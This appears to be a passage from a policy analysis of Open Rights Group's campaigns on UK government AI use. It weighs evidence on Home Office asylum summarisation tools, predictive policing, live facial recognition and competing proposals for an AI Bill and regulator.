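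The ICO's *Secretary of State for the Home Department (Home Office)* (2026), a decision of 8 June, upheld the Home Office's refusal to release further information about how it evaluated the pilots. The ICO accepted that the information related to the formulation of government policy and that the department had received some of it in confidence.

ORG's main finding was that Home Office specialists had checked only 203 ACS summaries between April and July. EIN's *Open Rights Group raises concerns over Home Office AI asylum tools* quotes ORG's finding that 22% failed an initial assessment. Illingworth gives the counts as 139 passes and 45 failures, which leaves 19 summaries unaccounted for. Specialists reviewed 56 summaries again, including some they had flagged but not failed, and failed 30 of them, or 15% of the original 203.

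ORG describes the 203 as "just 0.3% of total generated summaries", but nobody outside the Home Office knows that total. The percentage is based on about 70,000 cases, a figure Illingworth calculates by multiplying a monthly average of 17,515 by four. ACS was live for only about three of those months, and the number of cases may differ from the number of summaries. Tuckett's inspection also found that the queue for a first decision had fallen below 50,000 in November 2025. The true share may therefore be higher than 0.3%, though it is almost certainly small.

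A failure rate based on a small share can still be reliable. If the 203 summaries were chosen at random, the true rate on the specialists' first test was probably between 17% and 28%. But the Home Office has not published how the summaries were chosen. If the specialists looked mainly at difficult cases, they would have found more failures than a random check would.

ORG concluded that both the 22% and the 15% were "significantly higher" than the pilot's 9%. The comparison is doubtful because the specialists applied different tests. In the pilot, they rejected summaries that were inaccurate or missing information. In live use, according to a Home Office reply that Illingworth quotes, a summary fails if it is not useful for understanding the case or scores two or less for consistency. Specialists also score relevance, which covers whether the summary left out the most important facts, but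 a poor relevance score does not make a summary fail.

The newer test could therefore reject an accurate but unhelpful summary that would have passed in the pilot, or pass one that the pilot would have rejected for an important omission. So the figures do not establish that ACS has become less accurate. They show that the Home Office's own specialists rejected a substantial share of the summaries they examined, while caseworkers were receiving many more that nobody had checked.

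ORG's claim that there is "no quality assurance" for ACS summaries also needs qualifying, because its own findings include the 203 checks. Illingworth describes the gap more precisely, noting that the mandatory monthly check covers whether caseworkers read all the evidence but leaves out the AI summary. The reporting inbox received seven reports in four months, which is little reassurance because caseworkers can only report errors they notice.

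ORG also questioned whether the tools had made the system faster. It found that average monthly decisions since April 2026 were about 42% lower than in the same period of 2025, and that the average time between interview and decision had risen by 29%. These figures undermine any claim that the pilot savings have made the system faster overall, but they do not show that AI slowed it down, since staffing and the number of cases ready for decision also affect output.

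Ministers have conceded some of ORG's points. Anna Turley, who became border security and asylum minister in the summer, wrote in August that applicants "are not specifically told" about the use of AI. She also confirmed that the specialist testing of APS had ended, although Norris had told MPs in April that it was continuing. The Home Office says the tools are at too early a stage for an independent audit. It is preparing entries for the government's public register of algorithms "retrospectively", because development began before registration became compulsory.

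Every asylum caseworker now has both tools, so the argument that it is too early for an audit is weak. ORG wants the Home Office to suspend them, commission an independent evaluation and ask the borders inspector to investigate. Tuckett's inspection found that the reliability of APS varied, but his team gathered its evidence before the ACS rollout. The existing figures make a strong case for an audit, but the case for suspension depends more on how often a bad summary leads to a bad decision. Auditors could find this out by tracing the failed summaries through to the outcomes of those cases. Meanwhile, the Home Office could reduce the risk by giving applicants their summaries to check alongside the transcript.

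### AI elsewhere in the immigration system

ORG widened its criticism on 27 October 2026 with *Automated Discrimination*, a report by Fabio Chiusi (2026). The report draws on existing research, expert interviews and Home Office documents released under freedom of information law. It documents a broad range of systems but groups those being trialled with those already in use.

Age estimation matters because the asylum system treats children differently from adults. In July 2025, the government announced that it would use AI to estimate applicants' ages, subject to further testing, partly because this was likely to be the cheapest option. A wrong estimate could lead officials to treat a child as an adult, so the error rate for applicants near 18 is especially important.

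The Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases tool (IPIC) helps officials assess cases and choose which to deal with first. It raises a harder question under Article 22A than ACS does. If officials work down a ranked list and never reach the bottom, software alone may have determined who waits. Whether that counts as a significant decision would depend on how the delay affects the person.

Chiusi also describes software that searches the mobile phones of people who enter the country irregularly, and a system that gives couples a red or green light to flag possible sham marriages. At the border, the authorities use or are testing drones, satellites and automated surveillance towers. These tools mainly detect people, and whether someone may stay in Britain is a separate decision.

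He goes beyond this catalogue when he argues that the systems encode discrimination into border control. Bias in similar technologies is a good reason to test these systems, but showing that a particular one discriminates would require comparing its results for different groups. Chiusi says officials often cite national security when they refuse or redact answers, which makes such evidence hard to obtain. *New report*, Open Rights Group's accompanying press release, refers to "near total secrecy". That is too strong for ACS and APS, since the Home Office published its pilot results and ministers answered questions about both.

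Chiusi calls for a ban on some uses, including mass live surveillance of public spaces, and strict regulation of other high-risk systems before anyone deploys them. He also wants a fuller public register of government AI. ORG's campaign goes further, with the slogan "Ban AI in immigration decisions", whereas Chiusi still sees a possible role for AI in humanitarian assistance.

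## Should some uses of AI be banned? Policing, facial recognition and the call for an AI Bill

ORG wants Parliament to ban police from using predictive policing and biometric surveillance, even with safeguards. Predictive policing uses data and software to estimate where crime will happen or who will commit it. Biometric surveillance includes live facial recognition, in which cameras scan the faces of passers-by and software compares them with a watchlist. Police forces use both and want to continue.

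### How predictive policing works

Place-based systems use past crime records to identify small areas where more crime seems likely, and commanders send patrols there. Person-based systems score individuals on information such as their police record and associates, and a high score can lead officers to watch someone or stop and search them. Essex Police's Knife Crime and Violence Model also treats mental health problems and drug use as markers of criminality, according to Amnesty research described in Computer Weekly's *UK police forces ‘supercharging racism’ with predictive policing*.

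Critics of both kinds argue that police records partly reflect where officers have looked. Suppose, for example, that people commit 100 drug offences a month in each of two neighbourhoods, and each police patrol discovers one. If 30 patrols work in the first neighbourhood and 10 in the second, police will record three times as much drug crime in the first, although both have the same amount.

Software that allocates patrols in proportion to recorded crime will again send 30 patrols to one neighbourhood and 10 to the other the next month, so the error never corrects itself. If the software instead moves five patrols from the second neighbourhood to the apparent hotspot, police will record 35 offences in the hotspot and only 5 in the other neighbourhood. That sevenfold difference seems to confirm the prediction.

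A House of Lords committee called this a "vicious circle" in March 2022. The government largely rejected the committee's findings that July. It said that "a comprehensive network of checks and balances" already existed and that police should decide how to use new technology within the powers Parliament gives them.

The feedback argument is strongest for offences that officers discover themselves, such as drug possession. Victims report most burglaries, so a burglary map depends less on where patrols go, though people who distrust the police may report less. The National Police Chiefs' Council defended concentrating officers in areas with the most "reported crime", while Amnesty's criticism focused on stop-and-search and intelligence data, so judging a particular tool requires knowing what data it uses.

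### What Amnesty found

Amnesty International UK published *Automated Racism* in February 2025. The researchers used freedom of information requests, public sources, accounts from people in affected areas, and interviews with academics and community organisers. They found that at least 33 UK police forces, about three-quarters of the total, had used predictive tools. Of these, 32 had used place-based systems and 11 person-based ones, so ten had used both.

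These methods are good for finding out which tools police use and how people experience them. They are less suited to measuring how much a tool adds to existing discrimination, which would require comparing similar areas policed with and without it. Amnesty's UK chief executive, Sacha Deshmukh, exaggerated in saying that the systems decide who is a criminal based "purely" on skin colour or social background. The tools in the study also used other information, though some of it may be closely linked to race or poverty.

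Amnesty also reported that West Midlands Police had admitted its hotspot predictions were wrong 80% of the time. That is a poor record if officers treat predictions as facts, but the predictions could still help commanders decide where to send patrols. For example, if a randomly chosen area had a 2% chance of a crime in the same period (an invented figure), an area the tool flagged would be ten times as likely to have one. The prediction would be a much weaker reason for stopping someone who happened to be there than for sending a patrol.

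The Ministry of Justice has gone further towards predicting individual behaviour. In April 2025, the civil liberties group Statewatch released documents showing that the ministry was developing a system to predict who would commit murder. It was already using another algorithm to predict reoffending. Computer Weekly's *MPs propose ban on predictive policing* reports that Statewatch objected to the use of data on mental health, addiction and disability. Murder is rare, so even a fairly accurate system would probably flag many people who would never kill anyone.

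### The proposed ban

ORG coordinates Safety Not Surveillance, a coalition formed in June 2024 that now lists 25 partner organisations, including Amnesty UK, Liberty and Big Brother Watch. In a letter to the home secretary that July, the coalition (2024) called for a ban on predictive policing, whether it targets individuals, groups or places. The 17 signatories also wanted to ban biometric surveillance systems but did not define them, so it is unclear whether this ban would cover matching a suspect's photograph against police records after a crime.

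For other police uses of AI, the coalition proposed a public register, independent assessment and consultation with affected communities. It said that software alone should never decide someone's legal rights, and that everyone should be able to get a prompt human review, a written explanation from a human, and redress. The coalition would apply its transparency and accountability rules to any system that influences a police decision, whereas the 2025 Act's safeguards cover only police decisions made without meaningful human involvement.

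In June 2025, the Green MP Siân Berry tried to amend the Crime and Policing Bill to ban police from using automated decisions, profiling or AI to assess how likely people or groups were to offend. Eight other MPs sponsored her amendment, new clause 30, which also covered predictions based on someone's location or past criminal behaviour. Read literally, it might have prevented police from using software to identify repeat domestic abusers, but might still have allowed a map based only on burglary reports, because the map did not profile anyone. A second proposal, new clause 22, would have added safeguards for automated police decisions, including a right to request human involvement.

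The ban did not become law. In September 2026, the Joint Committee on Human Rights (JCHR), a cross-party committee of MPs and peers, noted that UK law had no such prohibitions and that public authorities were using predictive policing, as Rijo (2026) reported in *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers on AI*. MPs also rejected a separate amendment about live facial recognition at protests, by 426 votes to 89, according to TheyWorkForYou's *Crime and Policing Bill Report Stage* (2025).

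### The case for police use

The police chiefs' council argues that data helps forces make the most of limited resources. It calls hotspot patrols the "bedrock of community policing" and says they deter violence and antisocial behaviour. This is a reasonable case for sending officers where people report crime, but it does not address scoring individuals. The council also acknowledges that stop and search can harm Black people in particular, and says new guidance on data ethics and a race action plan will help forces tackle bias.

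During a six-month pilot of live facial recognition in Croydon, south London, more than 470,000 people passed the Metropolitan Police's fixed cameras and officers made 173 arrests, according to SC Media's *London police to expand live facial recognition use* (2026). One arrest led to a two-year prison sentence for a registered sex offender. The force planned to put cameras in the West End and Soho by the end of 2026.

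The pilot produced about one arrest for every 2,700 people who passed the cameras. The arrest total alone does not show how accurate the system was, which also depends on how often it matched the wrong person. A hypothetical rate of one false match per 10,000 passers-by would have produced 47 false alerts. It would also matter whether false matches were more common for some ethnic groups than for others. Open Rights Group's *End Pre-Crime* says the technology has disproportionately misidentified younger Black men, and Big Brother Watch cites a man whom police wrongly arrested after a match.

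Parliament has not passed a law specifically on live facial recognition, so police use it under general policing powers and data protection, human rights and equality law. Big Brother Watch wants the Met to stop using it until Parliament legislates. On 4 November 2026, the government promised new safeguards and an independent watchdog for police use of current and future technologies. The Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026) says that facial recognition helps police catch "thousands of dangerous criminals every year". That claim covers more than live cameras, so it cannot be compared directly with the Croydon figures.

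The new rules would be part of a Police Reform Bill covering England and Wales, according to EconoTimes' *UK Commissioner Backs Facial Recognition Rules, Seeks Oversight Details* (2026). The commissioner who oversees biometrics and surveillance cameras supports the plan but wants lawmakers to define the safeguards. The plan partly answers the complaint that police lack a clear legal framework, but it would regulate facial recognition cameras, which the coalition wants to ban.

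### Would better accuracy be enough?

Berry does not think it would be enough for police to address bias by using better data, testing their tools on different groups and dropping those that fail. In Parallel Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill Debate* (2025), she says that accuracy and bias "are not the only reason" to oppose these technologies, because they also infringe privacy and the right to be presumed innocent.

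In its strict legal sense, the presumption of innocence requires prosecutors to prove guilt at trial, and sending more patrols to a street does not change that. ORG and its allies apply the principle more broadly, arguing that police should not treat people as suspects because software predicts that they will offend. Suppose a system flags 1,000 people and 200 later commit a violent crime. Police would have targeted the other 800 for crimes they did not go on to commit. A more accurate system might reduce that number to 500, but the same objection would apply to each of those people.

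Banning prediction software would not stop officers from acting on hunches, which can be just as biased and harder to check. Police also make predictions without software when they protect someone from a former partner who has repeatedly attacked them, but in that case they are responding to what a particular person has done. Scoring someone partly on their friends or mental health treats them as a likely offender because they resemble other people. Daragh Murray, a law lecturer who has studied the Met's facial recognition, told Amnesty that this made stereotypes look scientific.

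This objection supports a ban on some person-based systems more clearly than a ban on every crime map. The EU's AI Act similarly bans some predictive systems that target individuals but not place-based ones. Campaigners such as Fair Trials wanted the EU to ban both, because maps can also lead police to concentrate stops and searches on people who live in poor areas.

Live facial recognition raises a different problem, because police use it to find people already on a list, not to predict who will offend. Greater accuracy would reduce wrongful stops, but police would still have to scan everyone who walked past. Whether that is acceptable depends partly on who is on the list. Many people might accept scans to find a violent fugitive but not to find someone wanted for a minor offence.

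### ORG's proposals for the public sector

ORG has also proposed rules for AI across the public sector. *AI and the Public Sector* (Mackenzie-Gray Scott, 2026), a paper for the group, counts more than 1,500 AI contracts worth a reported £3.35 billion. The total value of such contracts grew by more than 800% between 2018 and 2025. The contracts cover far more than decisions about individuals, so these figures show the growth of public sector AI better than its effect on people's rights.

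He mainly argues that people should not have to discover and challenge harmful systems themselves. Telling someone that AI was used "does little to alleviate any burdens" if they cannot do anything about it. He wants public bodies to prove that a system is lawful before using it. ORG made the same argument for keeping Article 22.

He sorts tasks by how much they vary and how badly a mistake could affect someone's rights, to help officials decide where AI is suitable. AI is most suitable for routine tasks where errors do little damage, such as directing an enquiry to the right department. It is least suitable for varied tasks where errors are serious, which would seem to include asylum interviews. Routine tasks where errors are serious are harder to classify, because staff may stop checking a system that is usually right and miss its rare mistakes.

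Mackenzie-Gray Scott makes eight proposals. Public bodies would publish impact assessments where possible, obtain authorisation for each use of a system, and seek new approval before using it for something else. Approval for high-risk systems would expire after a set period. Independent audits and compulsory incident reports would reveal problems. Changes to procurement and more open-source software would make it easier to replace a bad system. An independent authority, accountable to Parliament, could enforce these rules and block a system before anyone used it.

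Labour, Liberal Democrat and Green MPs wrote forewords supporting the paper. In Open Rights Group's *MPs call for public sector use of AI to be regulated*, Jim Killock argues that the government's efficiency claims are "likely to prove exaggerated". ORG cites a government estimate that AI could save £45 billion to £87 billion a year. The wide range suggests considerable uncertainty, but does not show that the savings will be small.

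### How the JCHR and the joint letter compare

The Joint Committee on Human Rights (JCHR) published its own proposals, *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI*, on 14 September 2026, after an inquiry lasting more than a year. It called for an AI Bill and a new regulator. It complained that powerful developers could pass liability to the organisations using their systems, even though those organisations often have fewer resources and are less able to find faults. For instance, a council that buys a fraud detection tool may not be able to examine how the supplier built it.

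ORG and nine other signatories, including Big Brother Watch, JUSTICE and Privacy International, then wrote to the prime minister, Andy Burnham. Their *Joint letter for rights-based AI Regulation* (2026), published on 1 December, makes five demands and calls the committee's report "a clear blueprint".

| Issue | Mackenzie-Gray Scott, for ORG | Rijo, on the JCHR report | Open Rights Group and others, December letter |
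|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Public sector | Public and private sectors | Public and private sectors |
| Bans | None among the eight proposals | Subliminal techniques, emotion inference, inappropriate profiling or use of biometric data, and very powerful AI that risks widespread serious harm | Technologies "fundamentally incompatible with human rights" |
| Approval before use | Impact assessment and authorisation for each use | Approval for high-risk systems | No specific demand |
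| Developers' duties | Mainly through procurement contracts and oversight | Due diligence, depending on role and risk | Mandatory duties across the AI lifecycle |
| Regulator | Independent, with power to block systems | Independent, with power to remove systems from the market | Independent, with enough power and resources to ensure accountability |
| Council of Europe AI convention | Not among the eight proposals | Give it full effect through an AI Bill | Ratify it |

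All three want an independent regulator with real powers, but they disagree about bans. In his conclusion, Mackenzie-Gray Scott calls for discussion and action on where the law should prohibit AI, but he does not propose a ban. The JCHR names several practices to ban but would settle the exact list through a public consultation. Its proposed ban on "inappropriate" profiling or use of biometric data could cover predictive policing and live facial recognition, or leave both legal. The December letter also leaves this open because it names no technologies to ban.

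The Joint Committee on Human Rights is more specific about automated decisions. Its *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026) recommends strengthening the UK GDPR and says that merely having a "human in the loop" does not amount to meaningful involvement. The committee also wants organisations to disclose their use of AI when it could significantly affect people. Mackenzie-Gray Scott accepts some role for such information, but does not want protection to depend mainly on individuals acting on it.

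The letter goes furthest on exemptions, ruling out any that would reduce "the ability to meaningfully protect rights". Read strictly, this could conflict with national security exemptions and the police's power to withhold safeguards. Mackenzie-Gray Scott has a more workable proposal for secret systems, which is independent scrutiny in private when publishing an audit would expose sensitive information.

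### The government's case for existing regulators

Labour promised in July 2024 to seek legislation on the most powerful AI models, but it has not introduced an AI Bill. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, defended the existing system before the Joint Committee on Human Rights in February 2026. He argued that the law should address particular harms, whatever technology causes them (*Human Rights and the regulation of artificial intelligence*, 2026, uncorrected transcript). An employer that discriminates is liable whether it used AI or a simpler statistical method.

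He said regulators in each sector could enforce existing law, and the government could act when it found a gap. His example was online safety, where ministers had sought powers to regulate chatbots that fell outside the existing rules. He also said the government did not have to choose between growth and rights, because people would adopt AI only if they trusted it.

This approach avoids imposing the same rules on a spelling checker and a medical system, and uses regulators who already know their sectors. But Narayan had not seen a single analysis of the gaps across government. When Baroness Chakrabarti asked which regulators could block a risky AI system, he pointed to the 2025 Act's conditions for automated decisions. Those conditions restrict how organisations use such systems but do not require a regulator's approval first. Chakrabarti said three regulators had told the committee that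 they could not stop a new AI product from being used.

Narayan acknowledged that regulators mostly check compliance after release. He said the AI Security Institute, a government body, helps by testing advanced models before release. According to the JCHR, the institute has no statutory powers and developers cooperate with it voluntarily. Testing a general-purpose model would also not show whether a particular police force or benefits office was using it fairly.

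At least 13 existing regulators have responsibilities relating to AI, and those who gave evidence to the committee asked for more money and closer cooperation, according to Computer Weekly's *Lack of resources greatest hurdle for regulating AI, MPs told*. A new regulator could coordinate their work, but without enough staff it too might leave complaints waiting.

The government's reply to the JCHR was due on 14 November but had not appeared when ORG published the joint letter on 1 December. The Home Office's facial recognition plans address one of the committee's concerns, but do not show whether ministers will accept an AI Bill, a single regulator or prior approval for high-risk systems.

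### Public support

Open Rights Group (ORG) is asking people to sign petitions for AI regulation and a ban on predictive policing, and to write to their councillors. Its campaign pages do not show how many people have signed. ORG's *Safety Not Surveillance* also advertises autumn town hall meetings in London, Manchester and Bristol, but gives no attendance figures.

Opinion polls suggest broad support for regulation. Mackenzie-Gray Scott cites a YouGov survey in which 87% of respondents backed a law requiring developers to prove that AI systems are safe before release. In a survey by the Alan Turing Institute and the Ada Lovelace Institute, 72% said laws and regulations would make them more comfortable with AI. Neither question was about banning predictive policing or live facial recognition, so the results do not show that the public supports the coalition's demands on policing.
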